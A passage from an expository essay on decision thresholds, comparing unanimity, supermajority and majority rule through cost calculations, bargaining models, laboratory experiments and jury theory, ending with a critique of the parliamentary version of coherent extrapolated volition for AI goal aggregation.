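| 100% | 0 | 40 | 40 | 100 |

The total is lowest where a slightly higher threshold would reduce external costs by as much as it would raise decision costs. This happens when 200(1 − *s*) = 80*s*, so *s* is 200/280, or about 71%. If decisions are harder to reach, with decision costs of 100*s*², the best threshold falls to 50%. With formulas of this shape, unanimity is best only if decision costs are zero.

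The group could also leave the matter to private choice. If that would cost each person 30, collective action in the first example is worthwhile only with a threshold between about 61% and 82%. Below that range, the risk of being overruled makes collective action worse than private choice, and above it the cost of bargaining does. If private choice would cost only 25, no threshold makes collective action worthwhile.

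Different decisions therefore call for different thresholds. Buchanan and Tullock expected people to want near-unanimity for decisions that could take away their property or other rights. Their example is municipal zoning, where changing the permitted use of a plot may require near-consensus among neighbouring owners. They expected lower thresholds for ordinary public business such as schooling, fire safety and mosquito control. Charging people for what they use can also replace a high threshold. If each household paid for its own street repairs, its neighbours would have little reason to want a veto over them.

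The calculation does not single out simple majority. To Buchanan and Tullock, 51% did not seem much better than 49%. The economist Dennis Mueller disagreed, because thresholds of half or less can let a group pass contradictory proposals. With a threshold of 40 out of 100, 43 members could pass a tax for street repairs and 45 could then repeal it. Such reversals would add to decision costs at every threshold up to one half, which often makes a bare majority the rule with the lowest total cost. Dougherty, Edward and Ragan (2013) reply in *The Value of Formalism* that a low threshold for making a decision need not also apply to reversing it. Four of the nine justices on the United States Supreme Court can agree to hear a case, but the other five can't vote to cancel the hearing.

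### Unanimity for the constitution only

Buchanan and Tullock wanted unanimous agreement on the constitution, but not on every decision made under it. *James Buchanan was committed to basic democratic values* (The Monkey Cage, 2017) explains that a rule that makes action harder protects people from decisions they oppose, but also lets others block decisions they favour. People would therefore not choose unanimity for daily politics, but they could agree unanimously to a lower threshold, knowing they would sometimes lose under it.

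Agreement on a constitution should be easier because people don't know how each rule will affect them. Buchanan and Tullock compared them to players settling the rules of a game before anyone sees their cards. Someone who expects to win some votes and lose others has no reason to favour a particular group, and wants the rule that works best for an average member. People may still disagree about how a rule would work, but they can settle that by discussion.

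This depends on people being uncertain about which side they will be on. People who can already predict their side will disagree about the threshold, as they do in Barberà and Jackson's model. Buchanan and Tullock acknowledged that their analysis had little relevance to a society sharply divided by class, race or religion if one of the groups already held a clear advantage when the society chose its constitution. Many societies that have written constitutions fit that description.

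Murray Rothbard, a libertarian economist who might have been expected to welcome a unanimity rule, also attacked the argument. In a passage quoted by the Mises Institute, he objected that Buchanan and Tullock merely assumed that everyone had agreed to the rules, and then treated decisions made under those rules as unanimous too. He called the result "a fallacious support for the status quo". The objection is sound against anyone who uses the theory to justify an existing constitution, but it doesn't affect the calculation, which can still help people choose a rule.

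### When simple majority is best

Buchanan and Tullock regarded unanimity as the ideal. In *The Costs of Decision-Making*, their book's eighth chapter, they describe decision costs as "the only rational economic justification" for choosing a lower threshold. Rae (1969), in *Decision-Rules and Individual Values in Constitutional Choice*, set decision costs aside and concluded that a person should choose simple majority if they want the group to adopt the proposals they favour and reject the ones they oppose, and mind both kinds of disappointment equally. Taylor (1969) proved this mathematically in *Proof of a theorem on majority rule*.

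If *k* of *n* people favour a proposal, adopting it disappoints *n* − *k* of them and rejecting it disappoints *k*. To disappoint as few people as possible, the group should adopt the proposal when *k* is more than half of *n*. This rule also gives someone who is equally likely to be any of the *n* people the best chance of getting their way.

For example, suppose each member of a committee of five is equally likely to favour or oppose any proposal, whatever the others think:

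| Votes needed | How often a member gets the result they want |
|---|---|
| 1 | 53% |
| 2 | 63% |
| 3 | 69% |
| 4 | 63% |
| 5 | 53% |

A unanimity rule does no better than a rule that lets any one member commit the committee to action, and both are only slightly better than tossing a coin. Under unanimity, a member can block every decision they oppose, but other members' vetoes block most of the decisions they want.

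The theorem assumes that wrongly acting is as bad as wrongly failing to act. If the aim is to maximise people's total gain, it also assumes that supporters gain about as much, on average, as opponents lose. *Simple Majority Voting*, the tenth chapter of *The Calculus of Consent*, objects that a majority vote ignores how strongly people feel, and treats equal intensity as a less plausible assumption than unequal intensity.

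For the calculation to hold, people must also vote honestly on each proposal separately. Suppose there are three projects, each worth 5 to one of Ann, Ben and Carla and costing the other two 1 each. None would pass on its own, even under majority rule. If the three adopt all the projects as a package, each person gains 3, for a total of 9. But under majority rule, Ann and Ben can adopt only their own two projects, so that they gain 4 each and Carla loses 2, for a total of 6. Under a unanimity rule, Carla could block this smaller package.

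Liza Charroin and Christoph Vanberg studied such vote trading with computer simulations and a laboratory experiment. In the simulations, unanimity did better than majority rule once the number of proposals was large enough. People in the experiment often missed complex deals and were less likely to make deals that harmed others. Real groups may therefore gain less from trading under unanimity than the simulations suggest, and may also do less damage by trading under majority rule.

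### How much worse losses must be than gains

The same reasoning gives a threshold when gains and losses differ. Suppose a proposal gives each supporter *g* and costs each opponent *l*. If a share *s* of *n* people support it, their total gain is *gsn* and the opponents' total loss is *l*(1 − *s*)*n*. The gain is larger when

*s* > *l*/(*l* + *g*).

The best threshold is one half if losses and gains are the same size, as in Rae's theorem, and three-quarters if each loss is three times as large as each gain. For example, if 75 supporters gain 1 each and 25 opponents lose 3 each, total gains equal total losses, and one more supporter would make the gains larger and favour adopting the proposal.

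The formula also shows how large losses must be to justify a given threshold:

| Threshold | Size of each loss compared with each gain |
|---|---|
| 50% | equal |
| 60% | 1.5 times |
| Two-thirds | 2 times |
| Three-quarters | 3 times |
| Seven-eighths | 7 times |
| 99% | 99 times |

If 99 members of a group of 100 support a proposal, the one opponent should be able to stop it only if that person would lose more than 99 times what each supporter would gain. This ratio rises with the size of the group, so no finite ratio justifies unanimity for groups of every size.

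When opponents would lose less than supporters would gain, the best threshold is below half. If each opponent would lose a third of what each supporter would gain, a quarter of the group should be enough to pass the proposal. The Supreme Court's rule of four makes sense on this basis, since hearing an unimportant case wastes some of the justices' time, while refusing an important one can leave a bad ruling in force.

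This calculation seems to require the comparison between people that Robbins thought had no scientific basis. In *The Rule of Unanimity*, the book's seventh chapter, Buchanan and Tullock pointed out that a person choosing a constitution can instead compare their own gains in the cases they expect to win with their own losses in the cases they expect to lose. But this works only if the person can expect to be on each side about as often as anyone else, which a member of a permanent minority can't.

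In *Minority Protection in Voting Mechanisms*, Grüner, Engelmann and colleagues tested whether people choose thresholds this way. Participants saw the range of gains and losses a policy could bring, then chose a voting rule before learning their own stake. On average, they adjusted the rule in the direction of the skew in those gains and losses, which gave their groups a larger share of the available surplus.

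A fixed threshold can reflect only the typical size of losses. Among 100 voters, a three-quarters rule lets 26 people block a new road because it would spoil their view, even though 24 people couldn't block one that would demolish their homes. Compensation or a separate protection for homes would address this problem better than raising the threshold for every road.

### Is doing nothing neutral?

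The formula gives a missed gain the same weight as a loss of the same size. Someone who thinks a group does wrong only when it acts would reject this and want a higher threshold. Much of the argument about *The Calculus of Consent* has been over whether Buchanan and Tullock could justify treating losses and missed gains differently.

In *Political Argument* (1965), the philosopher Brian Barry described five passengers in a railway carriage with no smoking or non-smoking label. Some want to smoke and others object. If smoking needs everyone's permission, one objector can overrule four smokers, and one smoker can do the same to four objectors if a ban needs everyone's agreement. A majority vote gives at least three of the five what they want, and they don't have to decide in advance which outcome counts as doing nothing.

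A no-smoking sign would change the case, because a passenger who chose the carriage because of it could reasonably complain if three others voted to smoke. The complaint would rest on what the passenger was entitled to expect, not merely on the fact that nobody had been smoking. It would carry much less weight if the railway company had put up the sign after taking a bribe from the people who objected to smoking.

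Rae made the same point about governments in his 1975 essay against consensual decision. A law can require, forbid or permit something, so a government that passes no law has in effect permitted it. Under a unanimity rule, a factory owner can blow smoke over a town without anyone's vote and then veto any attempt to stop it. Rae added that the rule would let him keep his twenty-seventh fur coat rather than feed someone else's sick child. He referred readers to Barry for several of his criticisms of Buchanan and Tullock.

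Changing the default doesn't solve the problem. Rae considered John C. Calhoun, the politician who defended South Carolina against a federal tariff in 1828 and later argued that major interests should each have a veto. A veto over new laws would not have helped South Carolina, because the tariff was already in force. Rae therefore read Calhoun as wanting a rule that also let people withdraw their consent from existing laws. Such a rule would have protected the planters who paid the tariff while putting the manufacturers who relied on it at risk of losing it.

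Rae acknowledged that other rules have some of the same faults. A majority can also miss changes that would benefit everyone, or consider only the proposals that suit its leaders. He objected to treating unanimity as the only rule under which nobody suffers from other people's decisions.

Buchanan and Tullock did consider the cost of inaction. They wrote that when people fail to take a worthwhile joint action, an external cost remains in place. They also counted agreements that never happen among decision costs. If reaching agreement were free, they argued, people would make every such agreement, because those who stood to gain could pay those who stood to lose.

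Buchanan and Tullock's example was a factory with a smoking chimney. Suppose the smoke does damage worth 1 to each of 100 households, and a filter would cost the owner 60. If each household pays the owner 0.7, the owner receives 70, installs the filter and comes out 10 ahead, while each household is 0.3 better off. Buchanan and Tullock proposed a tax and subsidy of this kind, and thought that everyone could vote for it. They concluded that if no such scheme could win unanimous consent even when organising it cost nothing, the externality was "only apparent and not real".

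This conclusion fails if the households are poor. If each can afford only 0.4, together they can offer 40, which is less than a filter costs, so the owner doesn't install one and the smoke damages their lungs as much as before. If the default were clean air, the owner would need the households' permission to pollute, and installing the filter would be cheaper than paying them 100 for the damage. The rule, the factory and the smoke are the same in both cases, but the result depends on who has to buy whose consent. Rae, too, thought that Buchanan and Tullock's analysis of the chimney was wrong.

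Buchanan's defence was that reform has to begin somewhere. Liberty Fund (2013) describes his insistence on starting from the "here and now" rather than from an imagined state that someone could easily perfect. An economist may suggest a reform as a possible improvement for everyone, and tests it by seeing whether people agree. If the status quo favours one group, reformers must compensate that group. This is often good practical advice, since people who expect compensation have less reason to fight a reform. It is much weaker as an account of justice, because the people who have suffered under an arrangement may have to compensate its beneficiaries to end it.

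Later critics questioned whether high thresholds protect minorities. Anthony McGann, a political scientist who defends majority rule in *The Logic of Democracy* (2006), argues that they protect only the minorities that are content with the status quo. In a group of 100, a minority of 20 that wants to repeal a law harming it needs 31 allies if the threshold is 51 votes, 47 if it is 67, and all 80 other members if it is 100. To block a new harmful law, the same minority needs 30 allies if the threshold is 51, 14 if it is 67, and none if it is 100. The minority should therefore want a high threshold only if it has more to fear from new laws than from existing ones.

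The political theorist Melissa Schwartzberg objects in *Counting the Many* (2014) that supermajority rules fail to give each member's judgment equal weight. She accepts that majorities make mistakes and that some decisions call for extra care, but argues that a group can slow a majority down without letting a minority overrule it. The formula *l*/(*l* + *g*) partly answers her objection, because it gives a no more weight than a yes only when opponents have more at stake, and does the reverse when supporters do. But this justifies only thresholds fitted to particular decisions, and few drafters of constitutions choose thresholds so carefully.

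### Irreversible mistakes and irreversible delays

A group can usually reconsider a proposal it has rejected, but it cannot undo some proposals once it has adopted them. This is a good reason for caution if the group expects to learn more by waiting.

Suppose a project will bring in 10 a year for twenty years if it works, and lose 10 a year if it doesn't. After four years the group will know whether it works, whether or not the group has started the project. If the project is irreversible, starting it by mistake loses 200. Waiting when it would have worked loses 40, because the group can still start it four years later. By the same formula, with probability in place of votes, the group should start now only if it is at least 200/240, or 83%, sure that the project will work.

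Waiting is also irreversible if the opportunity disappears. A mistaken delay then also loses 200, and the required confidence falls back to 50%. If the group could stop the project after four years but could never start it later, it should go ahead if its confidence is above 17%.

| | Group can still start later | Group must start now or never |
|---|---|---|
| Group can stop the project after four years | 50% | 17% |
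| Group can never stop the project | 83% | 50% |

These figures are how sure the group should be, not how many votes a proposal should need. They show that irreversibility can favour either side. Yudkowsky's idea is to take warnings from our distant future selves more seriously than their demands. This suits the bottom-left case, where a mistake is permanent and the group can safely wait. It doesn't suit a vote on whether to contain an epidemic, because infections that spread during a delay are permanent too.

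In the twenty-second *Federalist* paper, which Rae quotes, Alexander Hamilton described a country that needs peace while its ally wants to continue the war. The ally can prevent a peace treaty much more easily if it has to bribe only a blocking group rather than a majority. If nothing passes, the country keeps fighting, and a later treaty can't undo the deaths in the meantime.

Waiting also has less value when people can learn only by trying. In Fernandez and Rodrik's model, voters find out who gains from a reform only after adopting it, so postponing the vote for four years would leave them just as uncertain.

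### The reversal test

People may overestimate the danger of change simply because they are used to things as they are. Nick Bostrom and the philosopher Toby Ord proposed a way to detect this in *The Reversal Test* (2006). If someone thinks increasing some quantity would be bad, we can ask whether decreasing it would be bad too. If they say yes, they should explain why the present level is better than the levels on either side of it. If they can't, their view may come from status quo bias in the psychological sense.

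Bostrom and Ord's main example was human intelligence. Many people who oppose enhancing it would also oppose reducing it, but it would be a remarkable coincidence if evolution had produced exactly the best amount. The test doesn't prove that enhancement is good, because someone can pass it by showing that a change in either direction would be harmful or risky, or that there is reason to expect the present level to be the best.

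They added a second test to deal with the difficulties of making a change. Suppose a poison in the water supply is about to make everyone less intelligent, and people use a permanent therapy that exactly offsets it. Years later the poison disappears, and everyone will become more intelligent than before if nobody intervenes. Few people would then want to damage their brains to return to the old level. It is hard to see why anyone who wouldn't want to do that had objected to the higher level, unless they were worried about the process of getting there.

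A high threshold can produce the same pattern in a group even if no member has the bias. Suppose a public insurer pays 60% of medical bills. Of 100 voters, 55 want it to pay 65% and 45 want it to pay 55%. With a threshold of 67 votes, the group rejects both changes, although no voter thinks 60% is best. A defender of the threshold can't justify this result by the merits of 60%, so they have to show that changing the figure is costly, or that people have made plans around it and are entitled to rely on those plans.

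### Does unanimity reach better outcomes?

Dougherty and Edward (2005), in *A Nonequilibrium Analysis of Unanimity Rule, Majority Rule, and Pareto*, tested economists' long-held assumption that unanimity would be the best way to reach Pareto-optimal outcomes if there were no bargaining costs. In their model, policies lie on a line and nobody chooses proposals strategically. With random proposals, majority rule was almost always better than unanimity at selecting a Pareto-optimal policy. When people proposed their own favourite policies, majority rule did at least as well as unanimity.

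Suppose three voters favour 30, 50 and 70 on a scale from 0 to 100, and the status quo is 90. Every policy from 30 to 70 is Pareto-optimal. Under unanimity, the voter at 70 rejects anything below 50, so a random proposal has a 20% chance of passing and being Pareto-optimal. Under majority rule, the chance is 40%, because the voters at 30 and 50 both prefer any policy between 10 and 90 to the status quo. Unanimity prevents changes that would leave any voter worse off, but it also blocks many that would lead to a Pareto-optimal policy.

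In *An experimental study of the efficiency of unanimity rule and majority rule* (2014), Dougherty, Pitts and colleagues had people vote in a laboratory on policies that varied along two dimensions. Groups using majority rule reached the set of Pareto-optimal policies sooner than groups using unanimity rule, left it no more often, and were more likely to be in it at the end. In a 2009 version, they reported that giving participants complete information did not change the main result, though the people making the final proposals did not appear to choose them rationally.

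Someone who cares mainly about protection from losses can accept both studies and still prefer a veto, because the results don't show that majority rule is better by every standard.

A group may not need full unanimity to get the protection. Dougherty and Edward (2004), in *The Pareto Efficiency and Expected Costs of k-Majority Rules*, measured external costs by the expected number of people who lose from a vote and found that these costs become negligible over a range of supermajority thresholds. A proposal that harms many people will rarely get 80 or 90 votes out of 100.

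A threshold slightly below unanimity also prevents a few mistaken votes from blocking a good proposal. Suppose a proposal would benefit all 100 voters, but each has a 1% chance of misjudging it and voting no. A unanimity rule would reject it 63% of the time. A threshold of 95 votes would reject it less than 0.1% of the time.

Dougherty, Edward and Ragan used simulations to find the best threshold for 100 voters in three groups of 35, 30 and 35. On average, the first proposal left each member of one group 0.3 worse off, had no effect on the second group, and left each member of the third 0.3 better off. Results varied among individual members, as did members' judgments of those results. If a proposal failed, a better one followed, and each round left everyone 0.01 worse off.

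| How fast proposals improved | Rounds needed at most | Best threshold for a typical voter | Best threshold for the worst-off group |
|---|---|---|---|
| By 0.1 per person each round | 8 | 95 | 99 |
| By 0.1 at first, then by less and less | 60 | 82 | 88 |

A high threshold therefore works well if opponents use it to get a better proposal quickly. The best thresholds were much lower when each round brought a loss of 0.1 instead of 0.01.

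The result changed completely when one group of 50 voters lost more with each round of proposals and the other 50 gained more. Raising the threshold from 40 to 50 increased external costs, because the voters who gained eventually passed a more harmful proposal. The thresholds with the lowest costs were all below 38. Any threshold above 50 prevented the harm, but the voters then went through thousands of rounds without passing anything.

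The simulations count losses when a proposal passes but not the gains missed when one fails. If there is only one proposal to vote on, a threshold high enough to ensure its rejection therefore produces almost no counted loss, however much its supporters would have gained. Rae would also have counted the supporters' disappointment. The high thresholds in the table suit people who mainly want to avoid being harmed by a decision and who can expect a better proposal soon if they reject this one.

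## Holdouts, threats and hidden information under unanimity

People can sell a veto as well as use it to avoid a loss. The earlier project costs 90 and is worth 10 to Carla and 90 to Ann and Ben together. If Ann and Ben ask Carla to pay 9, she would gain 1, but she may refuse because they would gain even if she paid only 1. A *holdout* is someone who withholds needed consent in order to be paid for it. Ann and Ben can hold out too, and if each of the three insists on at least 4 of the surplus of 10, the project fails.

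The others can't easily tell whether Carla is holding out or would really lose from the project. She may not even care about it. An outsider can pay someone to refuse, as foreign powers paid deputies in Poland-Lithuania.

When people consent one at a time, the last to agree can demand the most. Suppose a railway needs ten plots of land, each worth 10 to its owner, and the completed site is worth 150. The company buys nine plots, which it could resell for 90 if the plan fell through. It would then pay up to 60 for the tenth, so the last owner can capture the whole surplus of 50. Every owner can see this, so nobody wants to sell first. If any nine plots would do, the company could leave out the owner who asked for the most.

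### Why negotiators tie their own hands

Economists often study such bargaining with a model that David Baron and John Ferejohn published in 1989. In the model, several people divide a sum of money. In each round, one randomly chosen person proposes a division. If enough people accept, the game ends. Otherwise the sum shrinks and a new round begins.

Suppose three people are dividing a sum that shrinks by 10% each time they reject a proposal. After a rejection, each can expect a third of the remaining 90%, so the proposer offers 30% to each person whose vote they need. Under majority rule, the proposer needs one other vote and keeps 70%, while the third person gets nothing. Under unanimity, the proposer needs both other votes and keeps 40%. The first proposal passes under either rule, so the model can't explain why groups that need unanimity so often get stuck.

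*Commitment and Conflict in Unanimity Bargaining* (Miettinen and Vanberg, 2024) adds a step before each round, in which everyone can announce a minimum share and try to bind themselves to reject anything less. Governments can do this, as Thomas Schelling had described, by making public statements that turn opinion at home against any concession, or by sending a delegate with authority to accept only certain terms. In the model, each announcement binds with a fixed probability. Otherwise, whoever made it finds a loophole, such as new information that gives them an excuse to back down.

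Suppose three people must agree unanimously on how to divide a sum that shrinks by 10% each round, and each person's announced demand has a 50% chance of binding them. In the toughest equilibrium (a set of plans where nobody can gain by changing only their own), each person demands about 45%. They can agree only if at least two of the three demands fail to bind, which happens half the time. If one demand binds, that person gets 45% and the other two accept 27% each, which is what they could expect from waiting.

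Carla gains nothing by asking for less. To get a deal when Ann also demands 45%, she would have to cut her own demand to about 27%. She can already expect that much from waiting, and she would give up the chance of 45%. Asking for more doesn't help either, because the others would then always prefer to wait.

The problem grows quickly with numbers. This table keeps the same assumptions and changes only the size of the group:

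| People who must all agree | Share each demands | Chance of agreement in a round | Average number of rounds | Value left after delay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 45% | 50% | 2 | 91% |
| 5 | 50% | 19% | 5 | 70% |
| 10 | 92% | 1% | 93 | 10% |

All but one of the demands have to fail in the same round, and with ten people that almost never happens. Each person then expects so little from waiting that they would settle for almost nothing, which encourages the others to demand almost everything.

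This tough equilibrium always exists under unanimity. A better one, in which everyone demands an equal share and they agree at once, exists only if announcements are likely enough to bind. Suppose each of the three demands a third. If Ben's demand falls through, he will accept 30%, and the proposer keeps the spare 3.3%. Carla could try to capture it by demanding 36.7% instead. Consider what happens when her own demand holds:

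- If both of the others' demands also hold, there is no deal, and she loses 3.3%.
- If at least one of them falls through, she gains 3.3%, unless she is the proposer and would have had the spare money anyway.

If each demand binds with probability ρ, raising hers pays when ⅔(1 − ρ²) is greater than ρ², which means when ρ is below about 63%. For *n* people, the equal division is an equilibrium only if

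ρ ≥ ((*n* − 1)/(2*n* − 1))^(1/(*n* − 1)).

This gives 82% for five people, 92% for ten and 97% for 27, the number of European Union members. In a larger group, somebody is more likely to back down, so there is more reason to gamble on it. Below the required level, every equilibrium of the kind Miettinen and Vanberg studied involves delay, though the delay causes little loss if announcements are rarely binding.

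More frequent meetings might help, since they leave less time for loopholes to appear and so give people less reason to gamble on them. But the tough equilibrium still exists, and if people settle into it, they can wait almost forever for enough demands to collapse at once.

### Requiring all but one

In Miettinen and Vanberg's model, the delay disappears if a proposal can pass with one person against it, because the proposer leaves out whoever demands the most. If everyone makes a tough demand, one person can secure a place in the deal by asking for slightly less, and the others then have the same reason to lower their demands. Demands fall until nobody asks for more than they could expect from waiting, and the first proposal passes. The same happens under every lower threshold down to a bare majority.

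With ten people, a 10% loss per round and nine votes needed to pass, the proposer gets 28%, eight others get 9% each and one gets nothing. Before the proposer is chosen, each person's expected share is 10%, compared with about 1% in the toughest equilibrium under unanimity.

Miettinen and Vanberg's model assumes that the person left out gets no share of the gain but loses nothing they already had. A real vote could raise that person's taxes or close their factory. The model therefore includes what Buchanan and Tullock called decision costs but not the external costs that unanimity prevents. It also assumes that people bargain separately, but two allies who always vote together could still hold out under an all-but-one rule.

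Miettinen and Vanberg nevertheless suggest this rule for the European Union. They cite a confidential survey of diplomats that found only six member states supported wider use of the existing qualified majority rule, and argue that governments might accept a much smaller step. This seems a sensible compromise where one government is the usual obstacle, although each government would have to consider how often it might be left out.

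They also point out that decisions in sensitive areas of EU policy have stalled since the enlargement of 2004, as the model would predict. But enlargement also made the members more diverse, which would make agreement harder even without tough bargaining. The 25 governments that negotiated the constitutional treaty did reach agreement, so having many vetoes doesn't always lead to deadlock.

### Delay in the laboratory

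In *Decision costs in legislative bargaining*, Miller and Vanberg tested whether people bargain harder when they have a veto. They had 48 Oxford students divide £20 in groups of three, and the sum shrank by 10% whenever a proposal failed. Half the students used majority rule and half used unanimity, and each played fifteen times with changing partners. Everyone in a group made a proposal and voted on all three, and the computer picked one of the proposals to count.

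In the first round, 87% of proposals passed under majority rule and 70% under unanimity. The difference was only just statistically significant, and Miller and Vanberg warned that the test might overstate the significance because it treated repeated votes as independent.

Some of this gap would exist even if everyone voted the same way under both rules, since three people are less likely to agree than two. But individuals also voted differently. Of those offered about 30%, which is what they could expect from waiting according to the theory, 64% refused under unanimity and 48% under majority rule. Of those offered more than 31%, about 90% accepted under either rule.

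Miller and Vanberg's explanation is that refusing is risky under majority rule, because the next proposer may leave you out, whereas under unanimity every later proposer still needs your vote. In the 22 cases where someone with a veto rejected the proposal that counted, that person had been offered 28% of the sum on average and was offered 32% in the next round. Each refusal cut the group's sum by £2, from £20 to £18, so the larger share raised the average offer by 16 pence, from £5.60 to £5.76.

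Unanimity produced much more equal offers, with almost all proposers asking for between 31% and 40% for themselves. Under majority rule, about half the first proposals were equal splits, but people soon learned to leave someone out, and in the last ten games more than three-quarters of proposals gave one person nothing. A failed first proposal cost the group £2, so the lower passing rate under unanimity cost each group an average of about 34 pence in the first round. Many people would accept that small loss to avoid being left with nothing, though real delays can destroy far more than a tenth of what is at stake.

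The participants couldn't announce demands or make speeches, so the experiment didn't test commitment directly. In *Group size and decision rules in legislative bargaining* (2014), Miller and Vanberg found that larger groups had more failed proposals under both unanimity and majority rule. Unanimity caused more delay in groups of both sizes, but the difference was no greater in large groups. This result counts against Buchanan and Tullock's expectation that a larger group adds more to the time and effort of reaching agreement under unanimity than under majority rule. It may not count against the commitment model, in which the extra delay comes from announcements that these participants couldn't make.

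Delay can be efficient. Suppose three people can divide 15 now or 18 next year, when each will have the same chance of proposing. Each expects 6 from waiting. Under majority rule, today's proposer can give one person 6 and keep 9, so the group settles for 15. Under unanimity, the proposer would have to give each of the others 6 and keep only 3, so they wait for the 18. *Bargaining in the Shadow of Uncertainty* (Agranov, Eraslan and Tergiman, 2023) tested the more general case in which the future sum is uncertain. As the theory predicts, majority rule sometimes led people to agree too early, and unanimity was then more efficient.

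### When only one person has a veto

If everyone has a veto, the vetoes partly offset one another, so a veto gives its holder a much larger advantage when no one else has one. Suppose Ann, Ben and Carla decide by majority, but the majority must include Ann. Ann needs only one of the others, so Ben and Carla compete to be her partner. *Voting And Vetoing* (Winter, 1994) showed that in its bargaining model, members without a veto get nothing in any equilibrium. It also studied setting a deadline for negotiations and adding more members without a veto as ways to limit this power.

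In *Veto power in committees* (2010), Kagel, Sung and Winter had groups of three divide money that shrank by either 5% or 50% when a proposal failed. Groups with a veto holder took longer to agree than groups without one. The veto holder was less willing to compromise than the other two and gained most when also making the proposal. *Dissertation abstract* (2007), on the same kind of experiment, adds that players without a veto favoured each other in their proposals and votes but didn't end up with larger shares. It suggests limiting a veto holder's right to make proposals, for example by not letting them chair the committee.

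The advantage can grow if each decision becomes the status quo for the next one. Suppose Ann has 20 out of a budget of 100, and Ben and Carla have 40 each:

| Proposal | Ann | Ben | Carla | Who votes for it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Status quo | 20 | 40 | 40 | |
| Ann's first proposal | 59 | 41 | 0 | Ann and Ben |
| Ann's second proposal | 99 | 0 | 1 | Ann and Carla |

Ben gains 1 from the first vote and loses 41 in the second. Ben and Carla would then both like to go back, but Ann can veto it. She can block any change that doesn't suit her, so her share can rise but never fall.

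Ben could avoid this by looking ahead and rejecting the first proposal. But in the model in Nunnari's *Dynamic Legislative Bargaining with Veto Power*, the veto holder eventually gets almost everything, however patient the players are and whatever they start with. Greater patience or fewer chances for the veto holder to propose only slows the process down. *Endogenous limits on veto power in dynamic bargaining* uses a different account of how players coordinate and finds that two players without a veto can protect each other if they are patient and start with large enough shares. Both results depend on a budget that players can divide however they like, so they apply better to grants and subsidies than to a choice between two treaties.

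### Why unanimous juries can convict the innocent

In the disagreements discussed so far, people want different things. People may also disagree because they have seen different evidence, and a unanimity rule can then lead them to ignore what they have seen. Timothy Feddersen and Wolfgang Pesendorfer showed this in *Convicting the Innocent* (1998).

Suppose twelve jurors all want to convict the guilty and acquit the innocent. Each has a private impression that is right 80% of the time. They vote without discussing the case, and conviction requires all twelve votes. This seems to protect the innocent very well, because twelve people will rarely all be wrong.

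But a juror's vote changes the verdict only if the other eleven have voted to convict. A juror who thinks the defendant is innocent may therefore vote to convict, reasoning that if their vote matters, eleven others saw signs of guilt and their own impression is probably mistaken. If everyone reasoned like this, the votes would contain no information about the evidence, and there would be no reason to trust the other eleven. In equilibrium, jurors who lean towards innocence vote to convict only some of the time.

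We can work out how often. Suppose half of all defendants are guilty and jurors want to be 90% sure before they convict. Let *a* be the chance that a juror votes to convict a guilty defendant and *b* the chance that they vote to convict an innocent one. A juror who leans towards innocence is undecided when

0.2*a*¹¹ / (0.2*a*¹¹ + 0.8*b*¹¹) = 0.9.

This makes *a* about 1.39 times *b*, which happens if jurors who lean towards innocence vote to convict 58% of the time.

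| Rule and behaviour | Innocent defendants convicted | Guilty defendants acquitted |
|---|---|---|
| Unanimity, all vote on their own impression | almost none | 93% |
| Unanimity, all vote strategically | 0.7% | 65% |
| Seven votes out of twelve | 0.4% | 2% |

With a threshold of seven, a juror's vote matters only when the other eleven are split six to five, so jurors do best to vote on their own impression. Majority rule convicts fewer innocent defendants and acquits fewer guilty ones than unanimity does when jurors vote strategically. The gap is much wider if jurors are willing to convict whenever guilt is more likely than not, because a unanimous jury then convicts about 14% of innocent defendants. A larger unanimous jury doesn't help, since jurors who doubt the defendant's guilt vote to convict even more often.

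The model leaves out much of what juries do. Jurors talk before they vote, and if they trust one another and agree on how sure they need to be to convict, they can pool their evidence and reach the same verdict under any voting rule. A split jury may also lead to a new trial instead of an acquittal.

Guarnaschelli, McKelvey and Palfrey tested the theory in *An Experimental Study of Jury Decision Rules* (2000) by having small groups use private clues to guess which of two states was true. As the theory predicted, many participants under unanimity voted for the equivalent of conviction even when their own clue pointed to innocence. But the theory also predicted more wrongful convictions under unanimity than under majority rule, and the groups made fewer. People followed the strategic reasoning less exactly than the theory assumes, and one stubborn or mistaken vote for acquittal is enough to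 stop a unanimous conviction. The experiment therefore supports the theory's account of how individuals vote more than its conclusion about verdicts.

### Separating doubt from refusal

Under unanimity, a no vote can mean "I have some doubts", which the group should weigh against what others know, or "this would harm me", which may be a reason to stop. In *Get Rid of Unanimity Rule* (2018), Laurent Bouton, Aniol Llorente-Saguer and Frédéric Malherbe proposed separating the two by letting members vote yes, vote no or cast a veto. A proposal passes if it has a majority and nobody vetoes it.

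Suppose twelve partners are considering a joint investment, and each has an impression that is right 80% of the time. Partners with doubts can vote no without blocking the proposal, so the group makes better use of what its members know than it would under unanimity, and makes as few mistakes as the jury with a threshold of seven. As under unanimity, a partner who knows that the investment would ruin them personally can still veto it.

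Bouton, Llorente-Saguer and Malherbe (2016), in *Unanimous Rules in the Laboratory*, found in an experiment that majority rule with a veto did better than unanimity, as their theory predicted. Participants' votes also fitted the model of strategic voting fairly well.

This is an improvement when people share a goal, but it doesn't prevent holdouts. Carla can still refuse to lift her veto until the others pay her, just as she could with a no vote under unanimity. The separate veto also works only if people keep it for serious objections. If someone vetoes every proposal they have doubts about, the rule becomes unanimity again.

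### How the baseline sets the price of consent

What a holdout can demand depends on what happens without a deal. In the bargaining models, people who fail to agree get nothing, so nobody has to accept a deal that leaves them worse off than that. If failing to agree would leave people with something worse than nothing, a holdout can make harsher demands. The parliamentary version of coherent extrapolated volition shows how much harsher they can become.

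In this version, each person has a delegate who represents their extrapolated wishes, and the delegates negotiate over what the AI should do. Bostrom suggested such a parliament in 2009 for someone unsure which moral theory is right, and Arbital later adapted it to humanity as a whole. The delegates must bargain as if a lottery would settle the vote, so that a proposal with 1% of the votes would have a 1% chance of winning. In fact, the proposal with the most votes wins. The pretence is meant to protect minorities, because without it even a narrow majority could do whatever it liked to everyone else.

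*A problem with the most recently published version of CEV* (Cederborg, 2023) describes a serious flaw in this arrangement. Cederborg imagined a tiny group of fanatics who believe that everyone else is a heretic who deserves the worst possible punishment. They sincerely want this and aren't bluffing to get a better deal. If a randomly chosen delegate might rule, the fanatics have a small chance of getting what they want, and everyone else will concede a great deal to remove that chance.

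Yudkowsky accepted the criticism in a note he added to Arbital's page in 2023, and put figures on it. Suppose 1% of people want to create a hell for everyone else, and that hell is 100 times as bad as the best outcome is good. Count the best outcome as 1 and an outcome with no benefit or harm as 0. For an ordinary person, the imaginary lottery is then worth

0.99 × 1 + 0.01 × (−100) = −0.01.

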